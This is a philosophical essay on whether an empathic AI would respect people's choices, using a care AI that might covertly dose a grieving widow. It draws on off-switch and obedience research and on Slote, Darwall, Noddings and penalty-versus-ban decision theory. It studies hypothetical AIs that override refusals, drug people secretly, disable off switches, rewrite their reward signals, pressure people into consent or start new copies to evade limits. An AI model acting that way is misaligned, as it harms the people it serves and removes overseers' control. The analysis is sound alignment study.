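Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options. π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, so its slope, π′(U), measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's real value. E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns more, σ² falls towards zero, and so does the first part of the formula. If she might still overrule the robot by mistake, the second part remains, and Δ turns negative. The researchers' example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child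 a big red off switch.

A confident AI might see the widow the same way, but her case is worse than the formula suggests. In the game, the human's decision depends on the quantity that the robot wants to raise. If that quantity is the widow's felt welfare, her decision does not depend on it, because she agrees that she would feel better after the treatment and still refuses. The AI therefore learns almost nothing from her refusal about how the treatment would make her feel, and π′(U) is close to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a case to lightning. A robot gains nothing by waiting to see whether lightning will strike it, because a strike carries no information about whether the action was good.

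Deference would protect the person if U stood for what she wants, because she knows that far better than the AI does, and an AI that was unsure of it would have good reason to listen to her. But that AI would escape the argument because its goal would no longer be to improve felt welfare, and uncertainty alone would not have protected her.

Even an AI that did aim at what people want might become less obedient as it learned more. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that works out a person's preferences from her orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If some of her orders do not serve her preferences, the robot can do better for her by ignoring those orders. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were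 best for her.

This is what one would hope for from a robot with an accurate model of a person's preferences. In a further test, a robot whose model left out some of the things she cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse for her than a robot that simply followed orders. When the model instead included irrelevant extras, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did well.

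An AI that recognises only the widow's feelings misses nearly everything that explains her refusal. If it assumes that everyone wants to feel better, it cannot explain her refusal and will treat it as a mistake. If it allows that she might prefer to feel worse, it can explain the refusal, but it might then try to make her feel worse, for example by hiding her favourite biscuits.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice such gaps. It obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) while checking how often its picture of the person's preferences explains her orders. If too many orders don't fit, it concludes that the picture is missing something and keeps obeying. This could help the widow, because an AI that could not understand her refusal would take that as a reason to leave the tea alone. But it only helps if the AI wants to get her preferences right. The researchers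 conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience for now.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee this.

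Designers might therefore try to keep an AI permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies defers more but does less good, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Companies that sell useful systems would be under pressure to make them more certain.

In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. The widow's AI can already draw on her voice, face and sleep, and might have records from thousands of other mourners who took the treatment.

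### Looking away from suffering

An AI whose signal worked like personal distress could also feel better by no longer noticing the widow. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists several ways people do this: they may think about something else, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, come to regard the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a friend in pain, and suggests that love, anxiety and the wish to be a compassionate person all play a part.

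If the AI took one of these ways out, the widow would keep her grief, but so would a widow who had asked for the treatment. A man who fell downstairs and shouted for help would get none. The AI would be neglecting people rather than respecting their decisions.

If the signal follows the AI's beliefs about her, ignoring her brings no relief. The AI would feel better only if it stopped believing that she was unhappy, and it needs accurate beliefs to run her house.

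The AI might be able to rewrite its reward signal directly, so that the widow's grief no longer registered. What it has learned to care about determines whether it would want to. Byrnes distinguishes reward, a signal inside the system, from desires, which are usually about things in the world that the system has learned to associate with reward. A system that wants the widow to feel better would predict that, if it deleted its sympathy, she would go on grieving and nobody would be left to help her. It would reject the plan, like the mother in Hinton's example who would not give up the instinct that wakes her. A system that wants the signal itself to improve would not have that reason to reject it.

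The argument's premise that the AI acts to improve felt welfare holds only if the AI wants the widow to feel better. Some empathic AIs might look away instead, so the argument would not cover them, but that does not help the widow if her AI wants her to feel better. Designers also could not simply pick the kind they prefer. Byrnes admits in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he has no great plan for controlling what a brain-like AI would want.

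### Why people rarely do this

Most people feel sympathy, but very few secretly drug a grieving relative to ease the grief. If the argument were right about empathy, one might expect this to be more common.

Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that sympathy gives people some motive to push the unhappy into experience machines, or to slip a magical antidepressant into their drinks against their wishes. He lists the lobotomies of the past alongside these examples. In his view, people seldom act on this motive because Approval Reward outweighs it. The argument allows for this, since it concerns an agent with no competing motive. The rarity of such behaviour is evidence that people have other motives, but it is little evidence of what sympathy would lead to without them.

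People also lack the opportunity to override a choice. No harmless cure for grief exists, and relatives and doctors notice the side effects of real sedatives, so the risk of a quarrel could be enough to stop the widow's son from drugging her. Many sons would refuse even if they were certain to get away with it, but it is hard to tell how many from their behaviour.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how much human decency depends on the risk of being caught. He notices that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone finding out. A pessimist, he writes, would conclude that nothing would restrain an AI powerful enough to rule out discovery. An optimist would reply that Byrnes also takes pride in being honest, even when nobody could find out. Byrnes believes such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only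 if the system develops them in the right way.

He also offers a more general reason for hope. A strong enough Sympathy Reward would outweigh every other motive, and a weak enough one would have no effect, so there should be a range of strengths in between at which the AI helps people without running their lives. Byrnes does not know where that range lies, and it may shift. As an AI finds better treatments and better ways to conceal them, overriding people's choices becomes more tempting, so a level of sympathy that was safe when the AI could do little might no longer be safe once it could, for example, cure grief.

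## Whether respect for agency can be derived from empathy

An AI that scores its actions by how the widow feels gives no weight to her refusal itself. A designer might correct this by adding respect for her decisions as a second motive. But if fully developed empathy already includes respect, as Michael Slote holds, the designer only needs to improve the AI's empathy. Many philosophers think this would not work, because they regard caring about someone and respecting them as separate attitudes.

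### Care and respect as separate attitudes

Immanuel Kant compared love and respect to physical forces in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In the translation quoted in *Kant and the Balance of Moral Forces* (Sanchez Borboa, 2023), love directs people "constantly to come closer to one another", while respect directs them to "keep themselves at a distance from one another". Kant thought that the moral world would collapse if either force failed. He meant duties rather than feelings, so someone can fulfil the duty of love by helping others without feeling any warmth for them. The duty of respect forbids degrading people or using them merely as a means. In the widow's case, love would lead her son to come to the house and help, and respect would lead him to leave her teacup alone.

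Marcia Baron challenges this sharp contrast in *Love and Respect in the Doctrine of Virtue* (1998). Respect can require people to come closer, as when someone listens to a mourner whom everyone else avoids. Love can also set limits. Kant wrote that, except with young children and the insane, nobody can benefit another person by forcing a gift on them based on the giver's own idea of happiness. Even Kant's duty of love would therefore rule out the tea, because the widow does not count the treatment as a benefit.

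The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes care, which responds to a person's welfare, from respect, which responds to their authority, including their right to make claims on others and to run their own life.

Darwall illustrates the difference in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with a man standing on someone's foot. The victim might get him to see the pain as a bad thing he could end, which is the same kind of reason he has to relieve pain anywhere. Or the victim might demand that he move, as someone with the right to demand it. The second reason does not depend on how much the foot hurts, so the man would have to move even if the foot were numb. Similarly, a covert dose would wrong the widow even though she would never feel the wrong.

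Darwall also compares a toddler who protests at eating broccoli with a middle-aged adult who does the same. Parents may give the toddler's protest little weight, but anyone who treated the adult that way would be failing to respect them. For Darwall, this failure to recognise a person's authority is the main fault in paternalism, even when the paternalist is right about what is good for the person.

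An action can therefore be caring and disrespectful at once. Fox (2019) argues that paternalists must act out of care for the person they overrule. In Fox's view, this care softens the insult and partly excuses misguided paternalism. But the act can still lack "recognition respect", which Darwall thinks people owe one another as persons. A son who overrules his mother and doses her out of love insults her less than one who does it to get a quiet evening, but he may still fail to show her this respect.

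The difference between a person's welfare and her authority to decide is clearest when she is undecided. Suppose another widow is almost evenly torn about the treatment and has promised to give her answer on Monday. Her feelings, hopes and fears will be nearly the same whichever answer she gives, so an AI that attends only to her welfare would learn very little from it. But Darwall's account allows the AI to give her the treatment if she says yes and not if she says no.

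An AI built on Darwall's account would need to represent who has authority over a matter, what that person has decided, and whether the decision still stands. It could not infer these things from someone's voice or sleep. It would not need empathy to represent them either, just as a bank's software can block transfers the account holder has not authorized without feeling anything for the account holder.

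### Respect as a form of empathy

In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), Slote tries to explain respect in terms of empathy, without appealing to a separate authority. He then defines autonomy as what an empathic upbringing tends to produce. Kantians usually work in the opposite order, starting with autonomy and treating it as the reason people deserve respect. By autonomy Slote means, roughly, the capacity to make decisions and act on them, which this discussion has called agency.

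Slote's main example is a parent with a weak sense of self who lives through a child's successes. When the child wants something different, the parent says, "you don't really want to do that", and believes it. This parent is deeply attached to the child but cannot tell the child's wishes from their own. Slote sees this as a lack of empathy, which he thinks makes the parent disrespectful. He concludes that, roughly, people respect someone if and only if they show appropriate empathic concern in dealing with them.

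Slote applies the same idea to societies. In much of the twentieth century, a girl who wanted to become a doctor might be told that she would really prefer to be a nurse. The Inquisition is a harder case, because inquisitors claimed to be torturing heretics for the good of their souls. Philosophers such as J. L. Mackie and Thomas Nagel have used religious persecution to argue that benevolence needs to be limited by independent rights. Slote replies that the inquisitors were not really benevolent. He points to what John Locke called their "dry eyes", and argues that people who persecute others do not try to see things from their victims' point of view.

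Empathy, as Slote understands it, takes in another person's aims, fears and hopes, not only how good or bad they feel. Roughley and Schramme (2015), in *On Moral Sentimentalism*, a collection of essays on Slote's work, report that he also argues, in reply to a critic, that taking on another person's emotion means taking in what the emotion is about, and that this brings a corresponding motivation. An AI with this kind of empathy would share something of the widow's love for her husband and her wish to go on mourning him. It would respond differently to a widow who had asked for the treatment, because she would hope for something different.

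Slote does allow some overrides. A parent can share a child's fear of the doctor and still take the child to the appointment, because the parent also empathises with the child's future, which would be worse without treatment. Such a parent may be visibly upset, and Slote thinks this shows a sensitivity to the child's point of view that the overinvolved parent lacks. He has since extended the argument to adults, holding that some interventions a Kantian would forbid can be respectful if the person who intervenes fully empathises with the person they overrule.

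### Whether a larger future would justify the tea

In *Can Empathy Ground Respect for Autonomy?*, Betzler (2015) tests this account using the visit to the doctor. As Roughley and Schramme summarise her argument, neither affective nor cognitive empathy alone amounts to respect. Affective empathy does not reliably track what is good for someone, because people can be wrong about what is good for them. Cognitive empathy does not in itself involve caring about the other person. She thinks a combination of the two would be unstable.

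She also argues that the mother takes her child to the doctor out of sympathy, not empathy. She has a point, because a mother who shared only the child's present feelings would share the fear and turn the car round. Slote replies that the mother vividly pictures the life the child might have without treatment and empathises with that. He refuses to separate affective from cognitive empathy, because thinking about someone's situation can arouse feeling for them. He accepts that people empathise more readily with what is close at hand, but says that a serious threat to someone's welfare can outweigh this.

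The same reasoning could lead the AI to dose the widow. It can picture her next summer, either laughing with her grandchildren or still lying awake at night. If empathy includes imagining her future, the AI might feel more for the woman she could become than for the woman who is refusing treatment now. It might also be sorry to overrule her, as the mother is sorry to frighten her child. It could then put the treatment in her tea, and Slote's account would give it grounds to claim that it had respected her.

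Slote could answer that the child does not understand the illness, whereas the widow understands the treatment and has reasons for refusing it. From her present point of view, the cheerful summer contains a loss, and an AI that ignored this would resemble the parent who says "you don't really want to do that". This is a good answer, but it requires the AI to consider her future from her present point of view, and Slote allows the parent to set aside the child's. His account would protect the widow much better if it specified when an empathic person may do this.

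Slote's example of a parent who refuses to let a son ride a motorcycle without a helmet makes the problem worse. Betzler objects that the parent seems to care more about the son's welfare than about his autonomy. Roughley and Schramme report that Slote seems to insist that, from the viewpoint of empathy, concern about serious welfare issues and respect for autonomy coincide. If that is right, respect gives people no separate protection when their welfare is seriously at stake, as it probably would be during many months of deep grief.

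In *Is Empathy All We Need?*, Baier (2010) mentions a case even closer to the widow's, in which a nurse feels empathy for a patient with a very low quality of life and ends that life, although the patient has not asked for this. Baier argues more broadly that empathy does not show which hurts are wrongs. Someone whose love is not returned is hurt but not wronged, while a thief may wrong a rich man without doing him much harm. Treating the widow covertly would be like the theft, since it would wrong her without causing her pain.

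In his *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), Slote says that his standard is fully empathic concern for others, not the empathy a particular person happens to have. He could therefore say that the nurse's empathy was incomplete. In *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy* (2015), Pauer-Studer doubts that empathy can be the test of whether empathy is appropriate. She points out that people may warm to someone who treats them and their friends well but has ignored another person's rights. They would need a standard other than empathy to see what was wrong with their reaction.

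This becomes a practical problem for anyone building Slote's account into an AI. To train the system towards full empathy, a designer has to decide which response to the widow counts as fully empathic. If the designer marks the covert dose as a failure because it overrules her, the training already relies on an idea of respect that does not come from empathy. If the designer marks it as a failure only when it makes her life worse, the AI may learn to dose her whenever it expects that to make her happier.

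Betzler also suspects that Slote's account is circular, because Slote treats respect as respect for autonomy and then defines autonomy as what respectful treatment tends to produce. Slote defends this definition by comparing it with causal accounts of other concepts, such as perception. Even if the comparison removes the circularity, it does not help the widow much. She is an adult who can already make her own decisions, so whether the AI will let her make them matters more to her than how people acquire that capacity.

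### Respecting people without understanding them

In *Empathy and Ethics*, Cottingham (2010) holds that respecting people means letting them pursue their projects even when one completely fails to empathise with them. If respect consisted in empathy, it should instead fail when empathy does. He thinks tolerance shows its worth when someone has tried hard to understand another person's behaviour and still finds it repellent or baffling, since behaviour one can relate to is easy to tolerate.

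Slote replies that many people overrate this kind of tolerance as a virtue. He thinks it is better to listen to those who disagree and really hear them, and that nobody can be fully respectful without being willing and able to see things from the other person's point of view. He has a point, since a son who leaves his mother alone and never asks why she refuses the treatment has hardly treated her well. But he has not drugged her, and that minimum of respect matters most if the AI cannot understand her.

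An AI might well fail to understand her, because it has never had a marriage or lost anyone. Suppose it has listened to everything she says about her grief and still sees no reason for her to keep a pain she could end. Cottingham's account still gives it a reason to leave the tea alone. Slote could only say that it should try to empathise better, and until it did, it might act on the empathy it had.

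Driver's *Caring and Empathy* (2010) discusses writers who argue that people with what she calls an empathy deficit, including autistic people, can still be moral agents who deserve praise or blame. Slote replies that many autistic people miss social cues but may still feel for others when somebody explains the situation. He also accepts that a person who could never feel bad about harming anyone would lack a full capacity for morality. But a person, or an AI, might reliably respect others without that full capacity, since someone who misses every sign of the widow's sorrow can still understand the word "no".

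Cottingham and Slote also disagree about how an empathic person should settle conflicts. Slote would prevent neo-Nazis from marching through Skokie, a town in Illinois where many Holocaust survivors lived, because a fully empathic person would feel more for the survivors. Cottingham objects that empathy only gives this person access to the pain on each side, and that comparing the amounts then decides the matter, as it would for a utilitarian. Slote says that he is criticising liberals for lacking empathy with the survivors, which does not sound like utilitarian reasoning to him.

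The method is risky for the widow, whichever of them is right about the label. In his summary of his later book *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010) in Roughley and Schramme's collection, Slote allows people to intervene against someone when they empathise with everyone involved and recognise that some have more at stake than others. His examples are men who abuse their wives and people who use harmful hate speech. The widow has harmed no one, but her children are miserable too, and an AI that weighed everyone's point of view this way might count their distress as a further reason to treat her.

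Blum, in his review of *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, describes another way to derive respect from care. He reads Slote as saying that making and acting on one's own decisions is part of a person's good. Anyone who cared about the widow would then care about her decisions. An AI built on this idea would count being overruled as a harm to her even if she never found out, which would correct the main fault in its earlier calculation. But this would be only one harm among others, so the AI could still overrule her if it expected enough relief from the treatment.

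### What a carer assumes and what a person says

Nel Noddings, one of the founders of the ethics of care, gives a more detailed account of how a carer should find out what someone needs. She distinguishes needs a carer assumes from needs the person expresses. For example, a school may assume that a boy needs more algebra, while he keeps saying he needs someone to talk to.

Noddings (2010), in *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, describes the usual course of caring in four steps:

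1. The carer listens or watches receptively, without pursuing a goal of their own.
2. The carer feels something close to what the other person is expressing.
3. The carer puts their own purposes aside for a time and takes up the other person's. Noddings calls this "motivational displacement".
4. The carer acts to help.

The order can change. When someone is suddenly and badly hurt, observers may feel empathy first and pay closer attention afterwards.

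Noddings warns about carers who think they already know another person's mind. They interpret the person's words from their own perspective and use them to confirm what they already believed. An AI that expected every mourner to want relief could easily make the same mistake with the widow. If she cried while refusing the treatment, it might take her tears as a sign that she didn't mean it.

An AI that followed Noddings's four steps would adopt the widow's own purpose of continuing to mourn her husband. It might find a recording of his voice for her or turn visitors away on the couple's anniversary. It would need to keep what she had asked for separate from what it had inferred about her, so that a confident inference could not replace a request unnoticed. It would also have to notice needs that people never put into words. A proud widower who has stopped eating may not ask for help, so an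 AI that waited for him to ask would let him go hungry.

Noddings does not think carers must satisfy every need someone expresses. Sometimes they have to explain why they cannot, or even convince the person that the need should not be satisfied, for the sake of others they care about. This would let the AI argue with the widow about the treatment, perhaps at length. But explaining and convincing are both done openly, and she could still refuse.

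Her account also gives some protection against a covert dose, because she thinks caring is complete only when the person cared for responds to it. The widow could not respond to a dose she did not know about, and her better mood would be an effect of the drug rather than a response to the care. This protection is weaker than Darwall's, because an AI might secretly treat the widow and accept that its care remained incomplete. Noddings says care ethics accepts one absolute rule, against deliberately inflicting pain, but that rule would not forbid the treatment, which is painless.

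### AI that responds to preferences

Most proposals for well-behaved AI refer to preferences, which a system can estimate from what people say and do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses the word "niceness" for a direct responsiveness to what others prefer. A nice AI would count the widow's wish to keep her grief as a reason to leave the grief alone, without first working out how she would feel if it did. This is close to Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis and implies the same answer about the tea.

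Niceness also avoids the difficulty Cottingham raises for Slote. An AI can respond to a preference it does not share or even understand, just as a waiter can bring someone a dish he finds disgusting. It would need to represent what the widow prefers, how strongly, and at what time, since her preference may change after the treatment.

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright objects on Kantian grounds that AI built on preferences treats a person's choice as a means. To a system that aims to satisfy the widow's preferences, her choices are useful because they show what she prefers and often help to bring it about. If the system could learn her preferences in another way and satisfy them more efficiently, it would no longer need her to choose.

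Suppose the widow is deciding what to put on her husband's headstone. The AI has read their letters and correctly predicts that she will choose a line from a song they used to dance to. It orders the stone while she is still thinking. This fully satisfies her preference about the inscription, but it takes away a decision that was hers to make.

Someone who favours niceness could reply that the widow also had a preference about who decided. She probably wanted to choose the words herself, and a nice AI would have noticed this and waited. This reply works in many cases, including this one, but a disagreement remains about people who do not much mind who decides. If the widow had only faintly wished to choose the words, the AI might reasonably have concluded that quick delivery mattered more to her. On a Kantian view, the decision belongs to her however little she minds, until she hands it to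 someone else.

Everyday cases give some support to both sides. A woman who orders her husband's usual breakfast while he parks the car does not seem to wrong him, even though she has only predicted what he would choose. A Kantian can say that he gave her permission by eating it for years without complaint. But few people would think it acceptable for her to cast his vote based on an equally reliable prediction. Acting on a prediction seems more acceptable when the decision is trivial and easily reversed, and the widow's treatment is neither.

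This dispute matters a great deal for the widow who is torn. If she says no on Monday, a preference-based AI will treat her answer as evidence of what she prefers. But it may also have years of recordings suggesting that she slightly prefers relief, and one word from someone so divided might not change its estimate enough to stop it. The table compares how AIs built on the five accounts would probably treat her and the widow whose refusal is firm.

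| Account | What the AI would need to represent | If the widow firmly refuses | If a torn widow says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slote's empathy | Her aims, fears and hopes, now and in the futures it imagines for her | Leaves the tea alone, unless it feels more for her imagined future | Could well treat her |
| Noddings's care | What she has asked for, kept apart from what it infers she needs | Helps her to mourn | Keeps listening, and may try to persuade her |
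| Carlsmith's niceness | What she prefers, how strongly, and at what time | Leaves the tea alone | Treats her if its other evidence outweighs her answer |
| Darwall's respect | Who has authority over the matter and what they have decided | Leaves the tea alone | Leaves the tea alone |
| Wright's Kantian respect | Whether she has actually made the choice, as distinct from what she would choose | Leaves the tea alone | Leaves the tea alone |

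Only accounts that do not derive respect from empathy or preferences reliably protect the torn widow, but they are the hardest to apply when it is unclear who has authority. Although the widow plainly has authority over her own mind, the AI may also have to decide whether she or her daughter has the authority to throw away her husband's clothes. The AI must also let the widow's refusal determine what it does, not just represent that refusal.

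An AI could also obey that record and still wear her down until she consents. If it wants her to feel better and may not treat her without her consent, it has a reason to get that consent, perhaps by asking again at three in the morning, when she is most likely to give in. It would therefore need to represent how it obtained her consent as well as whether she gave it.

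## Respect for agency as a weight or a fixed limit

A designer who gives an AI both empathy and respect for people's decisions has to specify what the AI should do when the two conflict. The designer could penalize the AI each time it overrides a decision, so that it weighs respect against how people feel. Or the designer could forbid overrides altogether, however much good they would do.

### A penalty for each override

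By the earlier figures, treating the widow openly gains 700 points of felt welfare and treating her covertly gains 1,190. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty, w, of 1,000 points for each override.

| What the AI does | Net result without the penalty | Net result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tea alone | 0 | 0 |
| Treats her openly | 700 | −300 |
| Treats her covertly | 1,190 | 190 |

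The penalty stops the AI from treating her openly, but a covert dose still comes out ahead. In the earlier notation, where G is her gain, R her loss from resentment and p the chance that she finds out, the AI now overrides her when:

G − p × R > w

A penalty of 1,200 would stop both kinds of override. But G grows with the length and severity of her grief, and w does not. If the grief were going to last 400 days instead of 300, a covert dose would gain 1,590 points and the AI would go ahead. Suffering that is long or severe enough outweighs any finite penalty, so the people in the worst pain would have the least say over what happens to them.

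One reply is that the amount a person can gain in a lifetime is limited. Suppose no treatment could improve the widow's day by more than 10 points, and she will live for at most another 40 years. The most she could gain is 146,000 points, so a penalty of 150,000 would rule out every override for her sake alone. The designer would have to apply the penalty for each person affected. If it applied only once per act, drugging a reservoir could benefit enough people to outweigh it. The penalty could also become too small if the AI found a way to lengthen her life or give her stronger pleasures.

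A penalty that large also interferes with ordinary help. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, suggests that if an act has only some probability of breaching a right, the reason against it should shrink in proportion. Suppose the AI could gain 2 points by turning up the heating while the widow sleeps, but there is a one in ten thousand chance that she left the room cold on purpose. The expected penalty is 15 points, which exceeds the gain, so the AI leaves the heating as it is.

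Huemer nevertheless favours finite weights. He notes that people can give rights great importance and still allow them to be overridden in extreme circumstances, and he doubts that there is evidence for anything stricter. This is a reasonable view of human conduct, since hardly anyone can do enough good to justify secretly drugging a neighbour. But a powerful AI might be able to do that much good every day, if it could cure grief or add decades of contentment to a life.

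### Adjusting the penalty

A designer could make the penalty grow with the stakes, for example by setting it at 90 per cent of the treatment's gain. The widow's gain of 1,200 points would then shrink to 120, and after subtracting the expected loss of 10 points from resentment, a covert dose would still come out 110 points ahead. If the penalty always equals the whole gain, overriding her choice for her own benefit is never worthwhile, however long she would grieve, so the penalty amounts to a ban.

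The designer could also raise the penalty for covert action by the amount of resentment that the AI expects to avoid through secrecy. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent and discovery would cause 500 points of resentment, the increase is 490 points. After this increase is subtracted, a covert dose gains 700 points, the same as an open one, so the original penalty of 1,000 points stops both.

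This is an improvement, because better concealment no longer makes an override more attractive. The underlying problem remains, because the AI would still treat any grief of 4 points a day that would last more than 375 days. The AI could also lower the surcharge by dulling her capacity for resentment, as the humanoids did with surgery. The designer would therefore have to base the surcharge on how she would react now, before anyone has altered her moods.

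Another approach is to limit how much relief can count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which the value of saving lives approaches 100 but never exceeds it, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a killing that is certain, but a large enough number can justify a risk of killing of up to 10 per cent.

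For the widow, the designer might cap the value of relief at 900 points and keep the penalty for an override at 1,000. The AI would then never dose her if it were certain that she still refused. But if her grief were bad enough to bring the value of relief close to the cap, the AI could dose her once it saw a 15 per cent chance that she had changed her mind, because the expected penalty would be only 850. With a penalty of 90,000, the AI would tolerate at most a 1 per cent risk of overriding her.

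Capping the total weight given to suffering can work against people who want help. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith considers a scale on which one person's headache counts as −1, two people's as −1½, three people's as −1¾, and a death as −2. No number of headaches outweighs a death on this scale, but the third person's headache adds only a quarter as much as the first's. An AI with one cap for everybody would have little reason to treat a mourner who wants help if it had already helped thousands of others. If each person had their own cap, the tenth year of a willing patient's grief would count for much less than the first.

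The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scales with upper and lower limits produce extreme caution near the top and recklessness near the bottom. An AI close to its upper limit has almost nothing to gain from a promising treatment, so it would refuse even a small risk. Near a lower limit, it has almost nothing to lose and might gamble with someone's health.

### Forbidding overrides

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights are "side-constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of their goals. He justified them, in a passage quoted by Essential Scholars (2022), by arguing that using someone for other people's ends fails to respect him as a separate person with only one life.

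That passage doesn't directly cover the widow, since the AI would be dosing her for her own good. But Nozick also opposed paternalism, and the fact that this is her only life is a reason to let her decide how to live it. It is less clear that this reason is decisive. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that she is a separate person could give the AI a strong reason to leave her alone, even if other reasons could sometimes outweigh it.

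A ban would protect her in the case as described, because the AI knows that she has refused. It is harder to apply to the rest of the AI's work in her house, because almost anything the AI does there has some chance of going against a choice she has made. If it opens the curtains at eight, there is a small chance that she wanted to lie in the dark, but if it leaves them closed, she may have been relying on the light to wake her.

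The obvious way to represent a ban in decision theory is an infinite penalty. An infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the AI cannot distinguish a tiny risk from a certainty. Smith's example is a doctor with three drugs that would cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent for the first drug, 1 per cent for the second and one in a hundred million for the third. The doctor should choose the third, but with an infinite penalty for causing a death, all three drugs score minus infinity. Tarsney (2018) calls this problem "Pascalian paralysis" in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*.

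The AI could instead compare the risk of an override first and consider feelings only to break ties. It would then rank the drugs correctly, but it would accept any amount of suffering to make an override even slightly less likely. If a man fell downstairs and the AI thought he was very slightly more likely to object to being helped up than to being left there, it would leave him on the floor.

A designer might apply the ban only when the AI is certain that an act is an override. Huemer objects that hardly anything is certain, so such a ban would almost never apply. Even while stirring the treatment into the widow's tea, the AI could not be certain that it was overriding her, because she might have changed her mind a minute earlier.

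The remaining option is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 10 per cent chance of being an override. Critics ask why the line should be at 10 per cent rather than 9 or 11. Tarsney offers a principled answer for simple cases. His example is a man with tickets to a big game who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is better than any outing and that breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon. If the man probably did promise, helping the friend is at least as likely as going to the game to meet any standard for a good result, and more likely to meet some. Tarsney concludes that the man must help if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that he promised.

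An AI that applied this reasoning to mourners would have a reason not to ask whether they wanted treatment. If 60 per cent of mourners would accept it, an AI that never asked would put the chance of overriding any one of them at 40 per cent, so Tarsney's rule would not stop it from dosing them all. Tarsney admits that the threshold looks too lenient for serious wrongs, such as punishing an innocent person, and presents it as a minimum that stricter principles could add to. A better rule would forbid the AI from treating anyone without their consent, since an AI that has not asked can be almost sure that it does not have consent.

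### Small risks that add up

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a further problem for thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots the skier. The marksman may kill a skier who is causing the avalanche on purpose, but never one who is doing it innocently, and he cannot be sure which kind either skier is.

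Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone is permissible, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 11.6 per cent. One might reply that the marksman should consider each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then imagine that he can hit both skiers with one bullet, so that a single act carries a risk above the threshold. It would be strange if he were allowed to kill them both with two bullets but not with one.

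For the widow's AI, this problem would build up over time. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of accidentally going against her wishes. Over ten years, it has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once. If it has to keep its total risk below 10 per cent, it must stop doing things for her after about three and a half months.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by basing the limit on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can complain only about the 6 per cent risk to himself, so the marksman may shoot both. This argument would help an AI that looks after a thousand homes and puts each resident at a small risk, but not one that spends ten years with one woman, because all the risks fall on her.

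Huemer has a more serious objection to counting risks person by person. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it. Each city contains a million innocent people. If the threshold is 10 per cent for each person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because no one in the cities faces more than a 10 per cent risk. The same rule would allow an AI to secretly choose one in ten of a country's mourners at random and dose them, including those who had refused.

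He also asks whose earlier acts should count towards the total. If jurors had to count only the risks they had created themselves, someone who had already sat on a jury might need stronger evidence than a newcomer. For an AI, the question is whether copies share one allowance. If they do not, a system that had used up its allowance could start a new copy and carry on.

Tarsney would judge each choice separately and never add up the risks. He thinks this fits the spirit of fixed limits, since a person should not tell a lie even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. He counts the single bullet as two choices when the marksman could also have shot each skier separately. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, his view forbids the shot, which he accepts is very counterintuitive. Judging choices separately would let the AI go on opening the widow's curtains. It would also let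 the AI carry out a harmful plan in many steps, as long as each step was unlikely to count as an override.

Another solution is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolute moral rules can guide risky choices if people disregard tiny chances of breaking them. People do this when they drive a friend to the airport despite the small chance of hitting a pedestrian. However, small risks can add up, and someone has to decide which ones are small enough to ignore.

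Smith suggests deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than only by how probable it is. This works quite well for the widow example. Opening the curtains would go against her wishes only if something unusual had happened, whereas putting a dose in her tea would normally go against them. But an AI that runs a household can strongly influence what is normal there.

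Despite these difficulties, the covert dose is not hard to condemn. The widow has said no, so the AI would almost certainly be overriding her, and a ban with any reasonable threshold would prohibit it. The risk problem affects how well a ban works in less clear cases.

A ban can also make a model more predictable and easier to test, which is why Anthropic sets "hard constraints" on a few especially high-stakes behaviours. It relies on judgement elsewhere because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Its guidance on paternalism weighs welfare against autonomy, so it is closer to a penalty than a ban.

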